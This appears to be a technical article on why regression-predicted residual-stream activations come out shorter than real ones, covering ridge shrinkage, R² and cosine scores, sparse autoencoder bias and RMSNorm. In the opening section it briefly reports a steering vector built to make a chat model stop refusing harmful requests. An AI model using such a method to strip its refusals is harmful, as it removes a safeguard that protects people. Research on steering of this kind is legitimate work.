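# Length loss and scale calibration of residual-stream vectors predicted by regression

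## What a predicted activation is and how it is written into a model

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each of them. The vector begins as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. Every layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result on top. This running sum is the residual stream. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, write one step of it as

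$$h_{l+1}(x) = h_l(x) + F_l(h_l(x)),$$

where $x$ is the input text, $h_l$ the vector at layer $l$, and $F_l$ whatever that layer contributes. After the last layer the model converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position. Anyone with the model's weights can run it on text and save the vectors at a chosen layer. Bello and colleagues did this for ten million tokens of The Pile, a public text collection. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) kept only the vector at the last token of each of 12,800 short neutral passages. The last token is a common choice because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the final vector can depend on the whole text.

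The same access allows writing. Activation steering, as *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) defines it, means changing a model's behaviour by modifying its internal activations while it runs. What the experimenter writes in is a steering vector, and the usual recipe for one is a difference of two averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} h_l(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h_l(x).$$

Here $P$ is a set of texts that show some behaviour and $N$ a set that does not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) studies contrastive activation addition, the version in which the texts come in matched pairs. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also scales the result to length one, which keeps only its direction. To make a chat model stop refusing harmful requests, Bello and colleagues took the average activation over 128 ordinary instructions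 and subtracted the average over 128 harmful ones.

All of this uses activations measured in the target model, the one being steered. A predicted vector is instead the output of a fitted map, which takes a vector of another kind and estimates the activation, or the difference between activations, that the target model would have had.

### Where the maps come from

One use of predicted activations is to carry vectors from one language model to another. Bello and colleagues map activations of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model onto those of the 9-billion-parameter version, then steer the larger model with a vector found in the smaller one. Sadeghi and Becker do the same across three model families. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, map word vectors instead of activations. For each word, they compute the direction at a given layer that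 most raises the model's tendency to produce that word, and they fit the map on pairs of these directions.

An activation can also be predicted from text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The second copy runs only up to the layer the activation came from, and a learned affine map converts its vector at the description's final token into the reconstruction. Editing the description changes the reconstructed activation. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, uses such edits to shorten a model's reasoning. Where the description contains a prediction of a "Wait" or a re-check, he replaces it with a prediction that the solution continues.

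In a third setting, the source is a specialist network for proteins or small molecules rather than a language model. Golkar, Kovalic and Ho (2026), in *AI Mindmeld*, fit maps from the embeddings of such networks to the states a language model has when it processes the name of the protein or molecule.

The last setting feeds a single model's final-layer vector back in as its next input. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) use this in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* to let a model "think" without generating text. Final-layer vectors do not resemble token embeddings, so a matrix first maps them into the embedding space.

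### The regression

An affine map is a matrix multiplication followed by a shift:

$$\hat y = Mx + b.$$

The vector $x$ is the source, $\hat y$ is the prediction, $M$ is a matrix with one row for each dimension of the target, and $b$ is a fixed vector called the offset. The map is strictly linear when $b=0$.

Ordinary least squares picks the $M$ and $b$ that minimise the total squared distance between predictions and stored targets, $\sum_i \|y_i - Mx_i - b\|^2$. Activations have thousands of dimensions, though, and $M$ has an entry for every pairing of a source dimension with a target dimension. With that many free numbers the fit will happily reproduce accidents of the sample. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the size of the matrix. Sadeghi and Becker give the objective in full:

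$$\min_{M,b}\; \sum_i \|y_i - Mx_i - b\|^2 + \alpha\|M\|_F^2,$$

where $\|M\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$. They choose the ridge strength $\alpha$ by trying values on texts held out from the fit. The penalty does not touch $b$. Minimising over $b$ alone gives $b = \bar y - M\bar x$, with bars for averages over the fitting data, and the prediction becomes

$$\hat y = \bar y + M(x-\bar x).$$

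The map predicts the average target activation $\bar y$ plus a correction that depends on the source's deviation from its own average. Murphy and Brostow subtract the averages before fitting, so they need no offset. The best matrix has a closed form, $M = S_{yx}(S_{xx}+\alpha I)^{-1}$. Here $S_{yx}$ sums the products of target and source deviations, $S_{xx}$ sums the products of source deviations with themselves, and $I$ is the identity matrix. As $\alpha$ grows, $M$ approaches zero and every prediction approaches $\bar y$.

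The training pairs can be the model's own weights instead of activations, as in the method of Zou and colleagues. Each token in the vocabulary has a row in the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, which the model uses to score that token as the next one, and a row in the input embedding table $W_{\text{in}}$. The map $W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger}W_{\text{in}}$, where the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, is the least-squares map from tokens' output rows to their input rows. *LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) accordingly measures its fit by how closely $W_{\text{out}}W_a$ reproduces $W_{\text{in}}$. But the method applies the map to final-layer states, which are not rows of either table, so a good fit on the vocabulary is at best indirect evidence of how well the map works on those states.

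### Which scores respond to length

Three numbers turn up in this literature as measures of fit. Mean squared error is the average of $\|y_i-\hat y_i\|^2$. R², which the work on text descriptions calls the fraction of variance explained, compares that error with the error of a predictor that ignores the source and always returns the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i\|y_i-\hat y_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|y_i-\bar y\|^2}.$$

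R² is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for the constant prediction $\bar y$, and negative for anything worse than the constant. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between prediction and target, $y\cdot\hat y/(\|y\|\|\hat y\|)$.

Multiplying a prediction by a positive number leaves its cosine with the target unchanged but changes the other two scores. Suppose a map gets the direction of every deviation $y-\bar y$ exactly right but makes each one half as long as it should be. The error is then half of each deviation, so the squared error is a quarter of the squared deviation and R² is 0.75. If the map instead makes each deviation twice as long as it should be, the error is as large as the deviation itself and R² is 0. The squared error is therefore four times as large when the deviations are doubled as when they are halved.

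Cosine similarity can be high even when a prediction contains little more than the average activation, because activations at a given layer often share a large average component. If the average activation has length 10 and the deviations from it have length 3 and are at right angles to it, predicting the average every time gives a cosine of about 0.96 but an R² of exactly 0. Subtracting the average from both vectors before computing the angle avoids this problem.

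The meaning of R² also depends on how a paper scaled its vectors before computing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length one for stability. Vitenko scales both the activation and the reconstruction to length one before comparing them. The squared distance between two unit vectors is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so a fraction of variance explained computed from them measures only the cosine and does not reflect any loss of length.

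### Writing by addition and by replacement

Addition leaves the existing activation in place and puts the new vector on top:

$$h \leftarrow h + a\,v.$$

The number $a$ is the steering coefficient. Since every layer adds to the same running sum, the extra term stays in the sum from that layer onward unless a later layer cancels it. Papers differ in the tokens at which they add the term. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add it at a single token, the line break before the second line of a couplet, to change the planned rhyme. Vitenko adds it at paragraph breaks throughout the reasoning, and Bello and colleagues add it at every token.

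They all divide $v$ by its own length before adding it. Sadeghi and Becker, for instance, use $h + a\|h\|w$, where $w$ is $v$ scaled to length one, so $a = 0.1$ adds a vector one tenth as long as the activation $h$. The division discards the length the regression produced, so the experimenter has to supply another. Without the division, the vector is added at the length the regression gave it.

Replacement substitutes the new vector for the existing one. Zou and colleagues do this at the input, using the mapped vector instead of the embedding of the token that the model would otherwise have chosen. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rescales each of up to 64 such vectors to the average length of a real embedding, then puts them in front of a second model's prompt as if they were word embeddings. Later layers at a replaced position have only the new vector to work from, so they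 must work without whatever it lacks.

Golkar and colleagues use a rule that lies between the two. At a placeholder token with state $h$, and with $\delta$ the output of the map, they set

$$h \leftarrow \|h\|\frac{u}{\|u\|},\qquad u=(1-\alpha)\frac{h}{\|h\|}+\alpha\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, not the ridge strength. At $\alpha=0$ the state is unchanged, and at $\alpha=1$ it takes the direction of the prediction but keeps its old length. The length of $\delta$ does not affect the new state for any $\alpha$ in this range.

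### Whole activations and displacements

A map can deliver an estimate of a complete activation, or an estimate of the difference between two activations, a displacement. A steering vector made from two averages is a displacement. The distinction matters for the offset. If the source moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$, the prediction moves by

$$(Mx_1+b)-(Mx_0+b) = M(x_1-x_0),$$

and $b$ is gone. Sadeghi and Becker use exactly this argument to justify sending a steering vector through $M$ alone. It applies equally to an edited description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rebuild the activation from the original text and from the edited text and subtract one from the other, so the offset of their final affine map drops out. Vitenko's reconstructor has no offset to begin with.

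Bello and colleagues instead compute the mapped steering vector as $Av+p$, where $A$ is their matrix and $p$ is their offset. This treats a difference between activations as though it were a complete activation. As a result, a steering vector of zero would map to $p$, a push in a fixed direction that has nothing to do with the behaviour, and reversing $v$ no longer reverses the result. Their transferred vectors still steered the larger model, which suggests that $p$ was either small relative to $Av$ or fairly harmless in that model.

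Displacements are suited to addition and whole activations to replacement. The reverse pairings are possible but awkward, because adding a whole predicted activation brings in a second copy of the average $\bar y$, and replacing an activation with a displacement leaves the average out. When a fitted $M$ makes predictions too short, the shortening affects all of a displacement but only part of a whole activation, because the average keeps its full length however poor the fit.

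### The fit and the behaviour

The regression is scored on stored activations, which Sadeghi and Becker take from neutral encyclopedia sentences at layer 14 (counting from zero) of a 32-layer Llama model. Steering is scored on the model's output, after the mapped vector is written in at that layer and seventeen more layers process the result. For sentiment, the score is how far the odds shift from negative words to positive ones after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". The least-squares objective has no term for those seventeen layers or for sentiment.

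Squared error penalizes a miss of a given size equally in every direction, but the downstream layers respond more to some directions than to others, and some of what a vector carries may be of no use to them. Yang and colleagues similarly note that when one model passes a vector to another, a separately trained classifier may recover information from it that the receiving model cannot use. Golkar and colleagues address this gap by training the ridge maps further on the language model's answers. This is effective but requires a set of questions with known answers and many passes through the full model.

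Without that further training, R² alone does not show whether a predicted activation will steer the model. Two maps can both score 0.75 with different errors. One predicts every deviation from the mean in the right direction but at half its length. The other reproduces three quarters of the variance perfectly and none of the remaining quarter. Doubling the first map's predicted deviations corrects them, but no coefficient will make the second map steer a behaviour that lies in the missing quarter.

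## Why least-squares predictions are shorter than real activations

Least-squares predictions are shorter than their targets on average, and an argument about rescaling explains why. The same argument shows that an ordinary least-squares fit can't get the direction of every deviation right while making each one half as long as it should be. Doubling the matrix of such a map would give another affine map with no error, so the original would not be the least-squares fit.

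### Prediction and error are orthogonal

Write $e_i = y_i-\hat y_i$ for the error, or residual, on the $i$-th training pair. Now multiply every prediction by a number $c$. The scaled predictions $c\hat y_i$ come from the affine map with matrix $cM$ and offset $cb$, so they were among the candidates for the fit. The total squared error $\sum_i\|y_i-c\hat y_i\|^2$ must therefore be smallest at $c=1$. Its derivative there is $-2\sum_i \hat y_i\cdot e_i$, and at a minimum the derivative is zero:

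$$\sum_i \hat y_i\cdot e_i = 0.$$

Summed over the fitting data, predictions and errors are orthogonal, that is, at right angles. Since $y_i=\hat y_i+e_i$, expanding $\|y_i\|^2$ gives three terms, and the cross term vanishes in the sum. With $n$ training pairs,

$$\frac1n\sum_i\|y_i\|^2 \;=\; \frac1n\sum_i\|\hat y_i\|^2 \;+\; \frac1n\sum_i\|e_i\|^2 .$$

The mean squared length of the targets equals the mean squared length of the predictions plus the mean squared error. This is Pythagoras' theorem, with the targets as the hypotenuse. Unless the fit is perfect, the predictions therefore have a smaller mean squared length than the targets. An individual prediction can still be longer than its target, because the identity concerns averages.

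Suppose a source vector occurs equally often with the targets $(3,4)$ and $(3,-4)$, both of length 5. The prediction with the least squared error is their average, $(3,0)$, which has length 3. It is shorter because the targets' second components cancel in the average. The prediction therefore differs from each target by an error of length 4.

The derivation applies to any predictor whose output can be scaled by changing its weights, as long as the fit has reached the minimum of the squared error. The map doesn't have to be affine, so a neural network with a linear last layer qualifies. A more flexible map gives longer predictions only to the extent that it reduces the squared error.

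The shortening depends on minimizing squared error over all matrices, including those that shrink vectors. Murphy and Brostow compare ridge regression with an orthogonal Procrustes map, which is the best-fitting rotation from one model's space to another's. If the target space is at least as wide as the source, the rotation leaves every length unchanged, however bad the fit. Least squares can reduce its error by shortening a prediction when the direction can't be predicted accurately.

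### The average keeps its length

Because of the offset, the average prediction equals the average target $\bar y$ exactly. Scaling $M$ alone, with that average held fixed, repeats the argument for deviations:

$$\sum_i\|y_i-\bar y\|^2 \;=\; \sum_i\|\hat y_i-\bar y\|^2+\sum_i\|e_i\|^2 .$$

Divide both sides by the left-hand side. The error term becomes $1-R^2$, so the predictions' share of the variance is R² itself. Length goes with the square root of variance, which gives the rule

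$$\text{typical deviation of predictions} \;=\; R\times\text{typical deviation of targets},\qquad R=\sqrt{R^2},$$

where "typical" means the root mean square. An R² of 0.9 costs the deviations 5% of their length, an R² of 0.5 costs 29%, and an R² of 0.1 costs 68%.

Suppose the average activation at some layer has length 60 and the typical deviation from it is 80. The typical length of a whole activation is then $\sqrt{60^2+80^2}=100$. A map with an R² of 0.64 has $R=0.8$, so its predictions typically deviate from the average by $0.8\times 80=64$. The average is unchanged, so the typical predicted activation has length $\sqrt{60^2+64^2}\approx 88$. Replacing a whole activation with its prediction therefore gives a vector about 12% too short. For a displacement, the shortfall is 20%: the difference between the predictions for two randomly chosen texts is typically that much shorter than the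 true difference.

Orthogonality also ties a prediction's length to its angle from the target. Pooled over the whole fitting set, the cosine between predicted and true deviations is exactly $R$. In this pooled sense, a least-squares prediction at an angle $\theta$ to its target has $\cos\theta$ times the target's length. An $R$ of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Stretching the prediction to full length does not change the angle, and it raises the squared error.

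### Shrinkage differs by direction

Each row of $M$ has its own weights, and squared error adds up over perpendicular directions. So for any unit vector $u$ in the target space, $u\cdot\hat y$ is the least-squares prediction of $u\cdot y$, the same as if we had fitted $u\cdot y$ separately. Each direction has its own R², and the standard deviation of the predictions along it is the square root of that R² times the standard deviation of the targets. The overall R² is the average of the directions' R² values, weighted by the variance of the targets in each direction.

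Take a target space with one wide direction and one narrow one:

| Direction | Variance of targets | R² | Variance of predictions | Spread kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 90 | 0.9 | 81 | 95% |
| Narrow | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 32% |
| Both together | 100 | 0.82 | 82 | 91% |

In the narrow direction, the map's predictions lose two thirds of the spread. The overall R² of 0.82 does not show this loss. On its own, it would suggest a good map whose displacements are about 9% short.

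Suppose a concept lies in the narrow direction, so that activations of texts expressing it average 6 units further along that direction than activations of other texts, with no difference along the wide direction. How much of this difference appears in the predictions depends on what the source contains. Because $y=\hat y+e$ for every text, the difference between the two groups' average activations is exactly the difference between their average predictions plus the difference between their average errors. If the source predicts the concept no better than it predicts other variation in the narrow direction, and the relation is roughly linear, the average predictions differ by only $0.1\times6=0.6$ units.

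That is 10% of the true displacement, less than the 32% in the table. The 32% counts all movement of the predictions along the narrow direction, including movement unrelated to the true activation. Averaging over texts selected by their true activation removes the unrelated movement, and the displacement that remains is R² times the true displacement instead of $R$ times. If the 0.6-unit vector is added at the length the regression gave it, it provides a tenth of the intended push and steers weakly, even though the map explains 82% of the variance.

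The source may encode the concept perfectly, while the unexplained 90% of the variance in the narrow direction is unrelated to the concept. The errors then average to the same value in both groups, so the mapped difference keeps its full 6 units. A low R² in a concept's direction is therefore a reason to expect a weak vector, but doesn't guarantee one.

Uneven shrinkage also changes a vector's direction. If a displacement has 5 units in both the wide and the narrow direction, and the predictions keep 90% of the first and 10% of the second, the result has 4.5 and 0.5. The true displacement is at an angle of 45 degrees to the wide direction, and the predicted one is at about 6 degrees. Rescaling the whole vector doesn't correct the angle, because the narrow part remains a ninth of the wide one.

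### What produces the error

For a given error on the fitting data, the identity determines how much length the predictions lose. That error has several causes, which affect predictions for new vectors in different ways.

The simplest cause is that the source lacks some of the information in the target. A verbal description omits much of the activation it describes, and a protein embedding contains no information about a prompt's wording. A better source would help with this, but more training pairs would not. Some of the variation may be present in the source but relate nonlinearly to the target, in which case a nonlinear map could recover it. Random variation in the targets also contributes, because it makes them longer but cannot be predicted. Part of the missing length may therefore be noise that no one would want to write into a model.

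Noise in the source has a subtler effect, which statisticians call regression dilution. Let the target be $y=\beta z$, and suppose the recorded source is not $z$ but $x=z+\text{noise}$. With $\sigma_z^2$ for the variance of $z$ and $\sigma^2$ for that of the noise, the fitted slope is

$$\beta\,\frac{\sigma_z^2}{\sigma_z^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If the inputs have a signal variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, the fitted slope is 0.8 times the true one. This smaller slope is right for new inputs with the same amount of noise, because a large recorded value is probably large in part by chance. But a steering vector is usually a difference between averages over many texts, and averaging removes most of the noise, so the fitted slope is too small for it. If the true difference between two groups is 3, the predicted difference is 2.4, and dividing by 0.8 reduces the error.

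The same thing happens with vectors of many dimensions. *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (Matsumura and Haga, 2025) notes that adding independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to $T$ recorded states effectively replaces the matrix $XX^\top$ in the least-squares solution by $XX^\top+T\sigma^2 I$. This is the ridge formula with a penalty of $T\sigma^2$, so noise in the predictors acts as a ridge penalty even if none was added deliberately.

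They studied echo state networks, which are recurrent networks with fixed random connections in which only a linear readout is trained. In a task that requires nonlinear computation, performance rose sharply once the input was strong enough, and the required strength grew as the cube root of the noise's standard deviation. When they replaced the noise with a ridge penalty, the required strength grew as the sixth root of the penalty. The two results agree if the penalty corresponds to the square of the noise's standard deviation, as the formula predicts. The match is approximate in their network because the noise passes through a nonlinear function. They also found that rounding error acts as noise, since the transition moved to weaker inputs when they calculated with more digits. Activations stored at low precision presumably carry a little of this noise too, but their experiments don't show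 how much to expect in a language model.

### The ridge penalty

A deliberate ridge penalty shortens predictions further. Consider the directions in which the source data vary independently of one another, and let $s$ be the sum of squared source deviations along one of them. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight for that direction by

$$\frac{s}{s+\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=100$, a source-space direction with $s=10{,}000$ keeps 99% of its weight, one with $s=100$ keeps half, and one with $s=10$ keeps 9%. The prediction along a target direction therefore shrinks more when it relies more on source directions with little variance.

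The length identity also gains a term. Setting the derivative of the ridge objective to zero gives $\sum_i e_i\cdot(\hat y_i-\bar y)=\alpha\|M\|_F^2$ instead of zero, and so

$$\sum_i\|y_i-\bar y\|^2 = \sum_i\|\hat y_i-\bar y\|^2+\sum_i\|e_i\|^2+2\alpha\|M\|_F^2 .$$

On the fitting data, then, ridge predictions are shorter than their R² would suggest. Scaling the deviations up slightly would recover some of the lost length and reduce the error, but a single factor cannot undo the shrinkage in every direction. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) analyses an estimator that amounts to a ridge solution multiplied by a single inflation factor. Compared with the unpenalised solution, the inflation mainly reverses the shrinkage along high-variance directions, while low-variance directions stay shrunken on balance. A steering coefficient applied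 to a ridge-mapped vector is also a single inflation factor, so it has the same limit.

*Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning* (Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues, 2015) gives an early statement of the shrinkage. It studies zero-shot learning, in which a system must assign labels that never occurred in its training data. The usual method maps an example, such as a Czech word's vector, into the space of the labels, here English word vectors, and picks the nearest one. The paper proves that with ridge regression, the largest singular value of the prediction matrix is never greater than that of the target matrix. For centred data, this means that the predictions' largest spread in any direction is no greater than the targets'. The proof relies on the factor above being at most 1 and also covers $\alpha=0$, and the paper concludes that lowering the penalty cannot remove the shrinkage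 entirely.

Their argument also supports the stronger claim that the predictions' spread on the training data is no larger than the targets' in any direction, not only the widest one. This is because the predictions are the targets multiplied by a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1. Shigeto and colleagues point out that their result covers only training data, though they expect the same tendency on new examples.

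*Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning* (2015) showed how this shrinkage harms nearest-neighbour search. When predictions lie close to the origin, the labels nearest the origin become "hubs", the closest matches for many unrelated examples. The paper proposed running the regression the other way, from labels to examples, so that the candidates shrink instead of the query. The share of correct first guesses rose from 0.7% to 31.5% with Czech words, and from 22.6% to 41.3% on a task of labelling animal pictures. The reversed regression is a different fit and not just a rescaled one, so these gains cannot all be credited to length. The supporting theory also assumes that data is spread evenly in all directions. Still, hubs became much rarer as errors fell. *Learning a Deep Embedding Model for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016) extended the argument to neural networks and also favoured mapping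 labels into the space of image features.

### New data

The results above that depend on orthogonality hold only for the data used in the fit. On other data, the sum $\sum_i e_i\cdot(\hat y_i-\bar y)$ can take either sign. The predictions are shorter than R² implies if the sum is positive and longer if it is negative.

Overfitting can make predictions on new text longer without making them more accurate. In the extreme, a map could reproduce its training targets perfectly, yet give predictions on new text that vary as much as real activations but are unrelated to them. These predictions would have the right typical length, but their squared error would be twice the variance of the targets, giving an R² of −1. Full length is therefore not evidence of a good map. A ridge penalty shortens predictions. When researchers choose its strength by held-out error, this shortening roughly offsets the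 length added by overfitting, at least for text like that used in the tuning.

Sadeghi and Becker's maps predicted less accurately on text unlike the text they were fitted on. The two researchers fitted them on 12,800 neutral passages made from 6,400 sentences, each used once in full and once cut in half, so the passages were less varied than 12,800 different sentences would be. On held-out text of the same kind, R² was between 0.48 and 0.70. If the length rule held there, the predicted deviations would be 69% to 84% as long as the real ones. On the question-and-answer texts and reviews that carried the concepts, R² fell to between 0.13 and 0.47.

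Predictions for the concept texts may have been shorter or longer than the 36% to 69% of real length that the square roots of R² would suggest. An error shared by all the concept texts would also lower R², although subtracting one group's average from another's cancels it. Sadeghi and Becker allow that part of the weaker steering they saw with mapped vectors may come from the maps. Since they scaled every mapped vector to length one before using it, that part would have to come from an error of direction.

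Measuring length and agreement directly is a safer check on new data. This requires one more quantity, which comes from research on sparse autoencoders.

### Bias and imperfection in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation as an offset plus a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. An L1 penalty usually keeps the number of active features low by adding the sum of the weights to the squared error. The network reconstructs an activation from itself instead of predicting it from another vector, but minimizing squared error still makes the reconstruction shorter than the activation, as in regression, and the L1 penalty shortens it further.

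Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate this with a single feature whose correct weight is 1. With a penalty of strength 1, the training objective is $(1-f)^2+f$, and its minimum is at $f=\tfrac12$. The autoencoder reports half the true weight even though perfect reconstruction was possible. To measure the effect in trained autoencoders they define the relative reconstruction bias

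$$\gamma=\frac{\mathbb E\|\hat y\|^2}{\mathbb E[\hat y\cdot y]},$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over activations. Dividing the reconstructions by $\gamma$ gives them the length with the smallest squared error. When $\gamma$ is 1, no rescaling can reduce the error, and the reconstructions are unbiased. When $\gamma$ is below 1, they are too short even by the standard of squared error.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe that an unbiased reconstruction is still shorter than the original unless it is perfect. Setting $\gamma=1$ in the formula makes the average of $\hat y\cdot(y-\hat y)$ zero. This is the orthogonality condition again, so the length identity follows.

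A numerical example helps separate the two effects. Suppose real activations have a mean squared length of 100 and an unbiased autoencoder has a mean squared error of 20. Its reconstructions then have a mean squared length of 80, so they are about 89% as long as the originals. Now suppose a penalty shortens each reconstruction to 0.8 times its previous length. The reconstructions fall to about 72% of the original length, the error rises to 23.2, and $\gamma$ is 0.8. Dividing by $\gamma$ reverses the shortening caused by the penalty, which returns the length to 89% and the error to 20. Stretching the reconstructions further, towards 100%, increases the error again.

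The same ratio, $\gamma$, distinguishes the causes of short regression predictions when computed from deviations. Ordinary least squares has $\gamma=1$ on its own fitting data, however low its R². A ridge penalty lowers $\gamma$ below 1 on the fitting data. Feeding clean averages to a map fitted on noisy sources also gives a $\gamma$ below 1, as in the dilution example above, where it is 0.8. A badly overfitted map has a $\gamma$ above 1 on new data.

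Computing $\gamma$ from whole vectors, as the autoencoder papers do, can hide much of the shrinkage. In the earlier example, the activations have an average of length 60 and predicted deviations of length 64. If something halves those deviations to 32, $\gamma$ is 0.5 when computed from the deviations alone but 0.82 when computed from the whole vectors, because the unchanged average makes up most of both terms.

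Measured values of $\gamma$ vary across autoencoders and models. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found $\gamma$ below 1 for standard autoencoders on a one-layer language model, and it fell further as the penalty got stronger. Their gated autoencoder, which applies the penalty only to the decision about which features are active and not to their weights, had a $\gamma$ of about 1. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on each of two small transformers, one trained on chess games and one on games of Othello. The typical $\gamma$ was around 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello. They suggest that the models or the data may account for the gap. A larger shared average in the chess activations would also make $\gamma$ higher for chess.

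The most direct measurement of how much error comes from wrong magnitudes is in an audit by Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. He worked with a synthetic model that squeezes 32 sparse features into 8 dimensions, and he compared two autoencoders with about four active features per input. One used an L1 penalty. The other, called TopK, has no penalty and simply keeps the four largest weights. For 5,000 held-out activations he froze each autoencoder's choice of features and refitted only their weights to minimise the reconstruction error:

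| Autoencoder | Reduction in squared error | Average change in weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The 22.5% rise measures the shrinkage, since refitting raised the L1 autoencoder's weights but left the average TopK weight unchanged. Refitting also removed almost two thirds of the TopK autoencoder's error, even though there was no shrinkage to correct, because individual weights were too high or too low in ways that cancelled on average. Some of the L1 autoencoder's 91.2% improvement must therefore come from correcting individual weights in the same way. Bal's refit also used the true activation of every input as its target, which isn't available to anyone who needs to predict it.

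In a test closer to what a user could do, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a standard autoencoder for the one-layer language model, froze its directions, and learned one rescaling and one shift for each feature, the same for all inputs. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the performance gap between the standard autoencoder and the gated one. They attribute the rest of the gap to the gated autoencoder's better directions, both for detecting features and for rebuilding the activation from them.

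## What LayerNorm and RMSNorm do to a written vector

Each layer of a transformer contains an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each token separately. In most current models, a normalization step rescales the residual-stream vector to a standard size before each sublayer reads it. When a short vector replaces an activation, this step removes the effect of its length on the sublayer's input, but it does not compensate for the length of a short vector added to an activation.

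### The two formulas

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm to make training faster and more stable. For a vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates, the version in current use is

$$\mathrm{LN}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+b_i,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_j h_j,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1d\sum_j(h_j-\mu)^2 .$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of one vector's coordinates, not the average activation $\bar y$ over many texts. Training sets the gain $g_i$ and the bias $b_i$ for each coordinate. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and PyTorch's *LayerNorm* sets it to $10^{-5}$ by default.

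RMSNorm omits the subtraction of $\mu$. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper substitute and found that it performed about as well while cutting running time by 7% to 64%. PyTorch's *RMSNorm* has no bias and puts the constant inside the root:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon+m}},\qquad m=\frac1d\sum_j h_j^2 .$$

Multiplying $h$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies every coordinate by $c$ and $m$ by $c^2$, so

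$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(ch)_i = g_i\,\frac{c\,h_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon+c^2m}} = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon/c^2+m}} .$$

The factor $c$ now appears only next to $\epsilon$. For a vector of length 100 with 4,096 coordinates, $m$ is about 2.4. With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, halving that vector changes the output by about six parts in a million. The constant $\epsilon$ matters only for tiny vectors. At length 0.2, it shortens the output by about 30%. The same argument works for LayerNorm, because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ also scale by $c$.

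Apart from $\epsilon$ and the gain, RMSNorm keeps a vector's direction and sets its length to $\sqrt d$, which is 64 for 4,096 coordinates. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) points out that the weights of the following attention sublayer can absorb the gain, which leaves a projection onto a sphere. However, the gain affects angles because it stretches some coordinates more than others, so two activations 10 degrees apart in the residual stream may be closer together or further apart after it. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained a 200-million-parameter transformer with a single gain for all coordinates, and it performed as well as the LayerNorm version. Unequal gains may therefore be unnecessary, but models commonly have them. The angles calculated below are those before the gain.

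LayerNorm also subtracts $\mu$, which removes the vector's component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. A sublayer behind a LayerNorm therefore cannot respond to that component of a written vector. With thousands of dimensions, this is usually a small loss.

### The skip connection carries the length

The usual arrangement, pre-norm, normalizes a sublayer's input and nothing else:

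$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h)).$$

The first term on the right is the skip connection, which carries the state $h$ around the sublayer unchanged, including its length. The model normalizes the state once more after the last layer, just before computing word probabilities.

The magnitude of the residual stream has almost no effect on what the next sublayer reads, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) concludes from this equation that magnitude can vary with almost no effect on the forward pass. But magnitude does matter when the sublayer's output is added back to the stream. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that the same output changes the direction of a short state much more than that of a long one.

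### Replacement

Suppose an experimenter replaces the state at one token with a predicted vector $r$. The next sublayer that processes this token alone computes the same output $u$ whether $r$ has length 100 or 70. The skip connection then adds $u$ to $r$ itself. If $u$ is orthogonal to $r$, the share of the squared length that $r$ still holds is

$$\frac{\|r\|^2}{\|r\|^2+\|u\|^2}.$$

Later writes dilute a short replaced state more than a long one, and the same formula gives a rough estimate of their combined effect. If the later writes are orthogonal to $r$ and have a combined length of 100, a replaced state of length 100 contributes half of the sum's squared length, and the sum points 45 degrees away from it. A state of length 70 contributes 4,900 out of 14,900, or about a third, and the sum points 55 degrees away from it.

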